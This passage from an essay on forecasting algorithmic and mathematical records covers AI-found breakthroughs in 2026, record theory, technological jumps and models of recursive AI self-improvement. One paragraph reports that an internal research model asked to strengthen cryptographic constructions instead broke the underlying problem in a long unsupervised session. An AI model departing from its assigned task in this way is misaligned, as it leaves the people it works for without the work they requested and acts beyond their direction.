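Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in a network, and that question into one about matrices. The new algorithm solves the matrix question. Suppose X has N rows and D columns, and Y has D rows and N columns, with D much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, but the problem requires at most N²/√D of them. Computing those one at a time takes D multiplications each, or N²√D in all. Fast matrix multiplication takes about N² steps because it computes every entry. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps for D up to N^(1/18). With N = 10^18 and D = 10, and ignoring constant factors, the three methods take 3.2,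 1 and 0.86 times N² steps, respectively.

The new algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks a matrix product into smaller and smaller products, much as Strassen's does. It skips every branch that leads only to entries that aren't needed. This saves work because the needed entries share nearly all of their smallest products. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two leading specialists, had come close when they tried similar approaches with the formulas of Coppersmith and Winograd, but these attempts failed. An older identity of Schönhage's, from 1981, turned out to have the right structure. The algebra had therefore been available for more than forty years.

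### One algorithm, many records

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a way to turn any fast algorithm for B into a fast algorithm for A. Computer scientists had mostly used reductions as evidence of hardness. If nobody could find a faster algorithm for A, then B was probably hard too. Many specialists were especially confident that the triangle problem was hard, because both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to it.

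When Claude found a fast algorithm for one version of the triangle problem, the same reductions turned it into algorithms for other problems. These set new records for tree edit distance (used to compare RNA structures), versions of the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit) and dozens of related problems. Someone counting records would see a cluster of breakthroughs in October 2026, although they all came from one discovery.

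But reductions work in only one direction. Deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line is at least as hard as 3SUM, so a faster 3SUM algorithm doesn't help with it. The fastest known algorithm for that problem still takes about n² steps, but the main reason to think it couldn't be solved faster no longer holds.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published on 27 October, presents an algorithm by an internal Claude model for deciding whether a logical formula can be true when each of its conditions involves at most three variables. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for this problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is also false, because it implies the weaker one. Forecasters who relied on the strong version to rule out a much faster method for sequence alignment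 can no longer do so, although the result does not provide such a method.

The improvements to 3SUM were easier to foresee than the first step. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote that their exponents "can certainly be improved" and identified where. The chain of reductions for 3SUM kept only a quarter of the saving from the matrix algorithm, because its designers had cared only whether some saving survived. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) soon gave reductions that preserve the full saving.

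Their view of the method's limits held up less well. They could not extend the speedup to k-SUM, the same problem with k numbers instead of three, for k of four or more. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) extended it to every odd k in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, using a different technique. They had been developing the technique to make the 3SUM algorithm easier to understand, and they describe the extension as an unintended by-product. They also removed the need for random choices when the inputs are real numbers, and *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) took that version further.

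### A base rate from old conjectures

Bergal's estimate of how long mathematical conjectures survive gives a rough idea of how unusual OpenAI's release was. AI Impacts collected the conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Many were still open, so their final lifetimes were unknown, and leaving them out would have made conjectures look easier than they are. Bergal dealt with this by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method common in medical studies where some patients are still alive at the end. At each age at which somebody resolved a conjecture, the method multiplies the surviving share by

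1 − (conjectures resolved at that age / conjectures still open and under observation just before)

Suppose a list has four conjectures. Mathematicians resolved one after 10 years and another after 50. The other two are still open, one after 20 years and one after 100. At age 10 the surviving share falls to 3/4. At age 50 only two conjectures remain under observation, because the 20-year-old one has not reached that age. Mathematicians resolved one of those two at 50, so the share halves to 3/8.

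Bergal fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years to the real list, leaving out the last point, at 750 years, where the estimated share is zero. At the curve's rate of about 0.6% a year, 4,000 problems would produce about 24 solutions a year. OpenAI's release contained about 234 full solutions, roughly ten years' worth. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the model's training to 28 August, so the model found these solutions in at most 39 days. At the base rate, 4,000 problems would produce two or three solutions in that time.

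The two groups of problems are only loosely comparable. A conjecture may have a Wikipedia page because it went unsolved for a century, while OpenAI's list presumably includes many less famous problems that people would have solved sooner. OpenAI may also have picked problems that suited its model. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that the company had not shared how it chose them. Bergal's curve is also biased toward conjectures that people remember, and its last hundred years are based on few cases.

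None of this explains more than a small part of the difference. If the true half-life were 20 years, we would expect about 15 solutions in 39 days, still far fewer than 234. For 234 to be the expected number, half of all such problems would have to be solved within about 15 months.

The 234 solutions in 39 days are better described as a one-off removal of about 6% of the open problems on the list than as a new yearly rate. A new model solves every problem it can on its first pass through a list, and a second pass by the same model would solve far fewer. How often such removals recur depends on how quickly better models appear.

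### When one cause acts on every problem

Two invented examples show why this matters for forecasts. In the first, each of 4,000 problems independently has a 0.6% chance of being solved each year. The number solved per year averages 24 and usually falls between 15 and 34.

In the second, every year has a 5% chance of bringing a new tool that solves 12% of the problems at once, and in other years none are solved. Each problem still has a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, and the yearly total still averages 24. But the actual total is either zero or about 480, so the forecaster who relied on averaging over many problems would be badly wrong every year.

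The history of any single problem looks the same in both cases, so studying the history of 3SUM could not have distinguished them. A forecaster would have had to compare many problems and look for years in which many records were broken. The 1970s were such a period in the textbook survey, but those advances were spread over a decade and came from many people. October 2026 was much closer to the second example.

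Reductions were a common cause alongside AI, since they linked the 3SUM and shortest-path records regardless of who found the algorithm. Anyone could have used the published literature to work out in advance which other problems could be solved faster with a better algorithm for the triangle problem, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams did more or less that when they listed the consequences. There is no similar way to work out which problems a new AI model will solve, and those problems may have nothing in common mathematically.

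Later events show the same dependence between companies. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, dates from the 1970s. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The two proofs give different bounds, which suggests that the companies worked separately. Two independent solutions to a problem that old would almost never appear on the same day by chance alone. Both companies probably became able to prove the conjecture at about the same time because they had similar models, and OpenAI may have released its proof sooner because Anthropic had just announced one.

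Even after a model becomes good enough to set a record, it may not do so until somebody asks it to try. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. Two other models soon solved one of them, the existence of groups that are not "sofic" (a question in algebra), in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The blogger concluded that often the only barrier was asking the right question. That may overstate the case, because people who know that a problem has just been solved also know that it is worth attempting. But the factoring records were similarly delayed until someone devoted the computing time.

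### Discovery and release

OpenAI published the results on 6 October, but the discoveries came earlier. By 21 September, OpenAI was reporting that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The papers that Aaronson links are dated 23 September to 5 October. OpenAI held the results while it consulted an outside group of mathematicians on how to share them, then published hundreds at once.

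A dataset built from publication dates would therefore record 372 results on a single day. Using the dates on the papers would spread them over about two weeks, and using the true discovery dates might spread them over five or six weeks. The choice of dates would not change the conclusion that the records were not independent, but it would make any estimate of how quickly one result triggered another unreliable. If the model worked on two problems at once, a paper dated three days after another may not have drawn on it.

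The 3SUM algorithm took a longer route to publication. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all of them. The session used 16 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement, and they spent the following weeks simplifying and extending it. They do not give the date of the session that broke the record.

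### Who saw it coming

Hardly anyone predicted the scale or the date. Xiaolei Wu, who found nearly all the major open problems of group theory on OpenAI's list, told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a day was about a year away. OpenAI has admitted that the pace surprised its own mathematicians. Earlier expectations were further off. Aaronson recalls that in 2006 even sceptical computer scientists would have accepted an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem as a sign that it was time to panic, an example they chose because it seemed so remote.

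Specialists also misjudged particular results. The release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis (RH), which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, all the important zeros lie on the centre line of a strip. The new proof showed that none lie in the outer quarter. Tim Santens had thought such a theorem "complete science fiction". Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it a theorem "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". By late November Anthropic had proved the full hypothesis.

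In computer science, experts' beliefs about which statements were true gave a forecaster some help, but their sense of how long the proofs would take gave almost none. According to Aaronson, nobody seriously doubted L = BPL, and many researchers had been closing in on another of the results, a limit on what simple quantum circuits can compute. Opinion on the Unique Games Conjecture was divided. The answer to the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson helped pose in 2007 and which concerns building quantum operations, was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

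The most accurate forecasters extrapolated from AI's progress and paid little attention to individual problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a page introducing a benchmark of unsolved problems, noted that AI had struggled with school mathematics in mid-2024 and was solving problems meant for top experts by the end of 2025. It said AI would probably "soon" solve problems no human had solved. This was correct, but the page did not specify how many problems, which ones or by what date.

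Extrapolating from AI ability can go wrong too. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have yielded 1,800 results, nearly five times as many as OpenAI published. The earlier problems were probably easier or better chosen, and a forecaster who knew only the success rate could not have corrected for that.

A forecast based on 3SUM's own history would have relied on decades of little progress and a widely held belief that no substantially faster algorithm existed. As with n log n for multiplication, that belief would have kept the estimated chance of a breakthrough low, however capable AI became. A forecaster who looked only at the trend in AI would not have been limited by that belief, but would have had no reason to single out 3SUM. Even someone who had seen OpenAI's list and knew that 372 of the 4,000 problems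 would yield a result could have given each only a 9% chance without a way to tell them apart.

The history of a problem sometimes limits how large the next advance can be. Aaronson had asked since 1998 how far quantum computers can outdo randomised ones when the only measure is how often they consult their input. The answer is an exponent, which researchers first placed between 2 and 6 and later between 3 and 4. OpenAI's release settled it at 4. Nobody could have predicted the date from the earlier bounds, but they had already shown that the last step could move either bound by at most 1.

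## Statistical models of when the next record falls

Extending a record series into the future requires an assumption about what produced it. The Poisson process assumes that records arrive at a steady rate but doesn't explain that rate. Record theory, a branch of probability, derives how often a record should fall from the individual attempts people make at a problem.

### Repeated independent tries

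Suppose that every try produces a result of random quality, that the tries are independent, and that people get neither better nor worse at them. A try sets a record if it beats all earlier ones. The first try always does, and the second has a 50% chance. After n tries, each result is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the newest one is the best is 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, as in Krug, in *Records in a changing world*:

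1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

| Tries | Expected records |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 million | 14.4 |

The formula holds whether good ideas are common or extremely rare, as long as no two results are exactly equal. That condition can fail for algorithms, because once someone reaches a lower bound, later attempts can tie it but not beat it.

Similar reasoning shows how long a record should last. Suppose people have made 100 tries. Once they have made 200, the best of the 200 is equally likely to be any of them, so there is a 50% chance that it was among the first 100 and the old record still stands. In general:

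P(the record survives) = tries so far / total tries by the later date

The chance that the record survives is therefore 10% at 1,000 tries and 1% at 10,000. The median record lasts until the total number of tries has doubled. Some last much longer, so the geometric mean of the growth in total tries is a factor of e, or about 2.7. Each wait is therefore typically about e times as long as the last.

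Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, give an intuitive explanation of why each record tends to take more tries to beat than the last. A record in the top 10% of possible results takes about ten tries to beat. The new record will be in the top 5% or so, and beating that takes about twenty. Occasionally the new record is far better than that, which raises the typical increase in tries from a factor of two to a factor of e (about 2.7).

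The mean wait for the next record is infinite, because extremely long waits are too common. But if we know how many tries it took to reach the latest record, we can estimate that the previous one came after about half as many. Krug concludes that records are predictable "only with hindsight, but not forward in time".

### Why constant effort doesn't fit

If research effort is constant, the number of tries is proportional to time, so each wait between records should be about e times as long as the one before, in years as well as in tries. Erdil and Sevilla checked for this pattern in machine-learning benchmarks and in speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They found that the gaps were roughly constant or grew slowly, and thought this too obvious to need a statistical test. By the formula, fifty world records in one game would take about 3 × 10^21 tries.

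Matrix multiplication doesn't fit this model either. If effort is constant, the total number of tries doubles over the second half of any long history, so that half should produce about 0.7 (ln 2) new records on average. But researchers set ten of the eighteen records for its exponent after 1997, in the second half of the series.

The textbook problems fit the pattern more closely. With constant effort, a problem whose first algorithm appeared in 1965 would have a 67% chance of an advance in the 1970s and an 18% chance in the 2010s. The actual shares of families that improved were 33% and 7%. Both are much lower than the model predicts, partly because many families had reached their lower bounds, but the proportional decline is similar. We would therefore expect some slowdown even if researchers had never lost interest, since each record makes the next one harder to set.

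### When research effort grows

The survival formula also works when effort changes, because it depends only on the number of tries. If people make 5% more tries each year, the total eventually grows by 5% a year too, and the chance of a new record settles at about 5% a year. It stays there because the number of tries per year grows as fast as each try's chance of setting a record falls. The chance that a record survives for t years is then about exp(−0.05t), as in a Poisson process.

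The statistician Mark Yang used this model to ask whether population growth could explain how often athletes break Olympic records. According to Krug, Yang estimated that the number of potential competitors grew by 8% between one Games and the next. At that rate, each event would have a 7.4% chance of a new record per Games, or about one record every 54 years. Athletes set records much more often than that, so most progress must have another cause. Later models assume that athletes improve over time, which also leads to a steady rate of records.

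Economists have applied the same idea to inventions. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, points out that US research employment rose sixfold over four decades while the number of patents stayed roughly constant. In an earlier version of the model, from Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, a patent is a record. An idea for a product earns a patent only if it is better than all earlier ideas for that product, so the hundredth idea has a 1% chance. A steady flow of patents therefore requires a growing number of researchers. A sixfold rise in forty years is about 4.5% a year, which would give each product a new patent about every 22 years.

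The number of tries determines how often records fall, but how much each record improves on the last depends on how common very good ideas are. For productivity to grow steadily in this model, the quality of ideas has to follow a Pareto distribution, in which exceptional results are much more common than under a bell curve. Each record then improves on the last by the same percentage, on average. If exceptional results are rarer than that, the percentage gains shrink from one record to the next.

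Jones (2022) avoids this assumption in *Recipes and Economic Growth* by treating ideas as combinations of ingredients. Ten ingredients make 2^10, or 1,024, possible recipes, and each further ingredient doubles the number. Most recipes are useless, such as chicken ice cream, but if people evaluate every one, each doubling has a 50% chance of producing a new record. The analogy fits algorithms fairly well, because one new technique can combine with many old ones.

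Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, while in Jones's the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so records come faster and faster. Jones argues that the evidence favours the second model, because the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. The trend in patents depends partly on which ones we count. Kortum left out inventions first patented abroad and noted that including them would have produced a clear upward trend.

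If the total number of tries at a problem rises a hundredfold, the expected number of extra records is ln 100, or about 4.6. At 5% growth a year, this rise would take 94 years. To make the same number of tries in a single year, researchers would have to work about 2,000 times as fast as in the year before, because the existing total represents about 21 years of work at the latest pace. If they kept up the new pace, we would expect only 0.7 records in the second year and 0.4 in the third. A sudden rise in effort therefore produces a burst of records but not a permanently higher rate. This may partly explain the burst of October 2026, although the new AI model was probably also better at each try.

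### An effort curve that can fit anything

Erdil and Sevilla object that the growing-effort model can fit any series of records if we can choose both how effort changed over time and how common good results are. In that case, the idea that records come from repeated tries explains very little.

The exponent of matrix multiplication shows the difficulty. We could infer that researchers made few new attempts between 1990 and 2010, when they set no records, and that the total number of attempts rose about a thousandfold between 2021 and October 2026, when they set seven. Both inferences may be true, but we could have invented a similar explanation for any other set of dates.

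The model is more useful if we can measure effort separately. Kortum did this for patents in related work and found that patenting rose with current research and fell with an estimate of past research, as the model predicts. Nobody has a comparable count of attempts for algorithms. Published papers are the nearest substitute, but they leave out most failed attempts. Erdil and Sevilla took a standard economic equation that links progress to effort and fitted it directly to the speedrunning data, but the fit was poor.

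The tries may not be independent either. In the public repository for OpenAI's integer multiplication algorithm, contribution 4,441 slightly improved on contribution 4,440. Two successive records so late in the series would be extremely unlikely if the tries were independent, but they are much less surprising if each contributor starts from the latest result.

A model of independent tries also fits other fields badly. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) compared 171 record series containing 5,278 records, from sports and video games to crop yields and laboratory evolution. Almost none matched the model with constant effort. If effort grows steadily, the waits between records should follow an exponential distribution, as in a Poisson process. The researchers could reject this for about 35% of the series, using a test that would wrongly reject about 1%. They could not reject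 it for the rest, but the implied growth in effort was at most 0.8%, which they thought too low to be the whole explanation. They wrote the paper in 72 hours as an experiment in fast science, so it is better evidence for the broad pattern than for the details.

The model fails in sport partly because the same people keep setting records. Four athletes set 48 of the 55 world records in the women's pole vault. Virginia Vassilevska Williams similarly contributed to at least three of the records for matrix multiplication. While someone like this is working on a problem, one record makes another more likely.

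Results that fall short of a record can also help a forecaster. The New York City Marathon's course record fell by 15% in its first five years and by only 5% more over the next forty. Berdahl and colleagues found, however, that the times of the top hundred runners changed considerably during the slow period. The textbook survey contains about eight algorithms per family, of which only two or three set records. The others could show whether people were still working on a problem and how close they came to the record.

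### Forecasting the size of the next gain

Erdil and Sevilla then tried to forecast records without assuming anything about effort. They took every speedrunning category with at least fifty world records among the 100 most popular games on the website speedrun.com. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records. They found that gains shrink in a regular way as records accumulate:

ln(ln(R₍t₎ / R₍t+1₎)) = α + β × ln t + ε

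R₍t₎ is the t-th record time in a category, and ε is a random error. The inner logarithm is close to the fractional gain for small gains, so the typical gain is about e^α × t^β. With the average values of α and β, −2.48 and −0.93, the first gain cuts the record time by about 8%, the tenth by 1% and the fiftieth by 0.2%. In the model, each category has its own α and β, which vary around common averages, so data from all the games contribute to each forecast.

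Erdil and Sevilla tested the equation by fitting it to the first ten records in each category and forecasting the 1,481 gains that followed. Its average error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for always predicting no gain. On a measure that gives more weight to large errors, the improvement was smaller, from 3.33% to 3.20%. A few very large gains accounted for most of that error, and no method predicted them well.

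Forecasting the record on a given date also requires forecasting when new records will come. For each category, Erdil and Sevilla checked whether the gaps between records were getting longer. If so, they extended that trend, and otherwise they picked past gaps at random. They combined these gaps with forecasts of the gains to simulate the record eight weeks ahead. The error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast that the record would not change.

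This combined result is clearly better than a forecast of no change, but most of the evidence for the method concerns the size of improvements. Erdil and Sevilla did not test the dates separately and said less about them. For categories where the gaps between records were not getting longer, the method could only assume that the next gap would resemble some earlier one. Even an eight-week forecast was possible only because speedrunners set records often, whereas algorithms for most textbook problems improve less than once a decade.

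### The same method on AI benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla also applied the method to 435 AI benchmarks with 1,552 improvements in the best score, all published by November 2021. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements. They measured progress in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% is a gain of 0.81 on this scale.

For the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, the model forecast the size of the last improvement from the earlier ones. Its error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. A version of the model in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, so the series are too short to show which version is right.

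For benchmarks, β was about −0.57, so gains shrank more slowly than in speedrunning. If β is below −1, gains shrink so quickly that the record can never pass a certain point. Erdil and Sevilla found no sign of such a limit and concluded that the benchmarks were far from saturated. They still expected progress to slow as models approached the lowest possible error rate, but they could not tell from the data when.

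If the median forecast is a gain of 1%, the 95% range is wide, from about 0.14% to 7.4%. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one in fifty improvements should be ten times the recent size. But their calculation gives one in fifty for a gain about 7.4 times the median, and a tenfold gain would be closer to one in ninety. At either rate, most single benchmarks would never have a tenfold gain, but the whole collection should contain about 15 to 35.

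The model still badly underestimates jumps like the one in matrix multiplication. OpenAI's September 2026 bound lowered the exponent by 0.113, about 700 times as much as the previous record did. If the errors were as large as those in the benchmark data, the chance of such a step would be less than one in a billion. The chance is so small because the model describes variation around a trend, while OpenAI's result came from a different method.

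Erdil and Sevilla acknowledged that in some games, slow progress suddenly gave way to much faster progress, a change they called a trend break. Only a few of the 25 categories had one, and none clearly had two. More complicated models with hidden states did no better than the simple equation, and there were too few breaks to test a model of when they occur.

### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for such jumps in 38 technological trends, which gives a rough idea of how often they happen. The researchers counted a jump as large if it added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and as robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable extension of the trend. Ten events met both conditions, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph.

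| Measure | Large, robust jumps |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% |
| Share of total progress | 14% |

These figures are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after people suggested they contained jumps. At 0.1% a year, a single trend has about a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade. But when jumps occur, they make up a substantial part of all progress. The 1.4% of data points is close to Erdil and Sevilla's 2%, although the two studies define a large step differently.

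The measured size of a jump also depends on which years we use to calculate the earlier trend. OpenAI's September bound for matrix multiplication represents more than 400 years of progress at the average pace from 2010 to August 2026, but only about 15 years at the average pace since 1969.

Some jumps were easier to foresee than others. An intercontinental missile has to travel very fast to cross the Atlantic at all. According to Grace, anyone who compared the trends in rocket and aeroplane speeds could have predicted a jump once rockets had enough range. The jump in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, was much harder to predict. Physicists understood the main theory of superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C), but in the 1980s researchers found materials that worked above 90 kelvin. The theory would have made a forecaster too confident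 that no jump was possible, as would the belief that n log n was optimal for multiplication.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Integer multiplication followed the same pattern in October 2026, when contributors improved on the new record within days. Matrix multiplication did not follow it, because the exponent soon reached its limit.

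The two AI trends that AI Impacts examined had no substantial jumps. Chess programs in 2008 were about four years ahead of their trend, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead in image classification. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

### Do innovations cluster?

Economists have argued about clustering for decades because Joseph Schumpeter thought that major innovations drive long waves of economic growth. Later writers turned this into the claim that major innovations come in clusters about fifty years apart. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003) argues that Schumpeter never made the claim in that form.

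Many of the early tests had serious flaws. Researchers disagreed about which innovations to include and when each happened. Some used tests designed for normally distributed data, although a Poisson process is the right comparison for counts of rare events. Others first divided history into periods that seemed to have many or few innovations, and random events nearly always look clustered when researchers choose periods this way.

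Silverberg and Lehnert found that the arrival rate of major innovations had grown by 0.5% to 1% a year. After they allowed for this trend, the yearly counts still varied more than they would in a Poisson process. Silverberg and Verspagen then tried more flexible trends and a model whose arrival rate also varies at random. This model fitted better, so some clustering was real. But the clusters did not recur at regular intervals, and one innovation did not make others more likely in later years.

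Silverberg and Verspagen conclude in *Breaking the Waves* that the data support only the weakest form of the clustering hypothesis. This means the number of innovations in a future decade is less certain than a Poisson process would suggest, and the dates of past clusters do not help predict the next one.

De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted repeating waves to yearly counts of such innovations from 1764 to 1976 and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The data cover only about three and a half of the longest cycles, and five overlapping waves can fit many irregular patterns. Correct forecasts for the years after 1976 would be much stronger evidence of regular cycles than this fit.

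### Testing one record series

A simple test for clustering divides a record series into equal periods and counts the records in each. In a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance of these counts (their average squared distance from the mean) should be about equal to the mean. A higher variance suggests clustering, and a lower one suggests that records come at regular intervals. The table applies the test to the exponent of matrix multiplication, using the six decades up to each date.

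| Series ends in | Records in each decade | Mean | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1, 5, 2, 0, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| October 2026 | 1, 6, 1, 0, 3, 7 | 3 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

A forecaster in 2025 would have found no good evidence of clustering, because a Poisson process would produce a ratio of at least 1.4 by chance about 22% of the time. By late 2026 the evidence would have looked fairly strong, because a ratio of at least 2.8 would occur about 2% of the time. Part of the change comes from the new records and part from starting each decade a year later, which moves the 1986 record into a different decade and by itself raises the ratio from 1.4 to 2.0.

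Even a reliably high ratio would not show what caused the clustering. The test also gives the tiny record of 2014 the same weight as the large one of September 2026.

Most record series are much shorter than this one. If a problem has ten records over ten decades, the variance-to-mean ratio has to reach about 2 before we can reject a Poisson process at the 5% level. If the records really do cluster, and the true variance is twice the mean, the test would detect this only about 37% of the time. Failing to find clustering in ten records is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

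The textbook families provide even less data, averaging fewer than three records each, including the first algorithm. Combining many families would help only if their records were independent, and those of October 2026 were not.

### How rare is a breakthrough?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of evidence about advanced AI, concludes that fundamental breakthroughs in AI algorithms are rare and hard to predict by extrapolating past trends. It says the statistical evidence is very limited but suggests that sudden large gains are unlikely but possible. This closely matches Erdil and Sevilla's conclusion. The report adds that a breakthrough might take years to matter if developers first have to adapt it to existing hardware or test it at a larger scale.

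At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year, a thousand trends would still have about one large jump a year between them.

The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that progress since January 2025 had largely continued along the rapid trends described earlier. This is weak evidence about the chance of a breakthrough, because if a change as large as the Transformer comes every 14 years on average, any given year has a 93% chance of passing without one.

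## What the record implies for automated self-improvement

Models of record-breaking usually treat research effort as an outside input supplied by people. If AI systems did the research, effort would depend on past progress, because a more efficient algorithm would let the same chips run more AI researchers. The software intelligence explosion hypothesis holds that this loop would make progress faster and faster without new hardware.

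The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that this isn't certain even if AI fully automates its own research. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows, or something else may run short, such as computing power for experiments.

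### The feedback equation

The argument for an explosion has four steps:

1. AI systems become able to do all the work of human AI researchers.
2. A company's chips can run only so many of these systems at once. If a better algorithm halves the computation each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many.
3. The larger group finds further improvements, which increase its size again.
4. Improvements also get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the group grows fast enough to outweigh this.

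An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 makes the last step precise:

growth rate of S = θ × E^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. It is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling E raises the growth rate by 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling S lowers the growth rate by 29%.

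If effort rises in proportion to S, as in the second step, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, software efficiency doubles r times for every doubling of cumulative effort.

The table compares two cases, assuming that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

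| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 111% |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 17 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so progress can be fast for years even when r is below 1. With r = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in seven and a half years. In reality, lower bounds or physical limits, which the equation omits, would prevent this.

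The value of r determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last.

### Estimates of r from past research

Nobody can calculate r for matrix multiplication or most textbook problems, because nobody recorded the effort spent on them. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) looked for fields with at least rough data on both effort and progress. They compared the simplest estimate of r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with estimates from statistical models that allow for random variation.

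| Field | Simple ratio | Model estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

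The first two ranges are approximations from the published standard errors, and the range for the US economy assumes that more research doesn't slow progress down. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results, and efficiency here means how little practice the program needs.

The figures for the US economy use data from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which argued that research effort has grown much faster than productivity. Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate was r = 0.32, assuming λ = 1. If AI research had returns that low, each doubling of software efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last, and the loop would soon fade out.

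The best software data come from Stockfish, a chess program. Volunteers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day and counted a gain of about 100 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4, nearly three times the model's estimate. The ratio is reliable only once both growth rates have settled. For example, if effort stayed constant while a young program was still improving quickly, the ratio would be infinite.

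The central estimate is above 1 in all four of the other software fields, but the whole 90% range is above 1 only for satisfiability solvers. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, uses r = 1.25 from this work and allows roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. According to Cunningham and colleagues, historical estimates by Erdil and colleagues and by Eth and Davidson (2025) both imply that software progress wouldn't accelerate on its own with a constant number of human researchers. Any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to research effort.

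### Why past data leave r so uncertain

Each of the four fields at the bottom of the table has only one data point on progress, an average rate. Erdil and colleagues started with a broad range for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used that rate to narrow it. The rate for satisfiability solvers is especially weak because it combines the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance with one sentence from the study by Fichte and colleagues, which said that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But that study also found that the credit can't be divided cleanly between the two.

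A longer data series doesn't always make it easier to separate λ from β. The US series covers 67 years, but research effort and productivity rose together so closely that it contains only about three years' worth of independent information for this purpose. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that this measure of research had no effect on productivity.

Measuring effort is also difficult. In four of the software fields, Erdil and colleagues counted people who had published papers on the subject, which leaves out useful ideas from neighbouring fields. A narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimate of r. Progress may also increase effort, since researchers tend to join fields already making progress.

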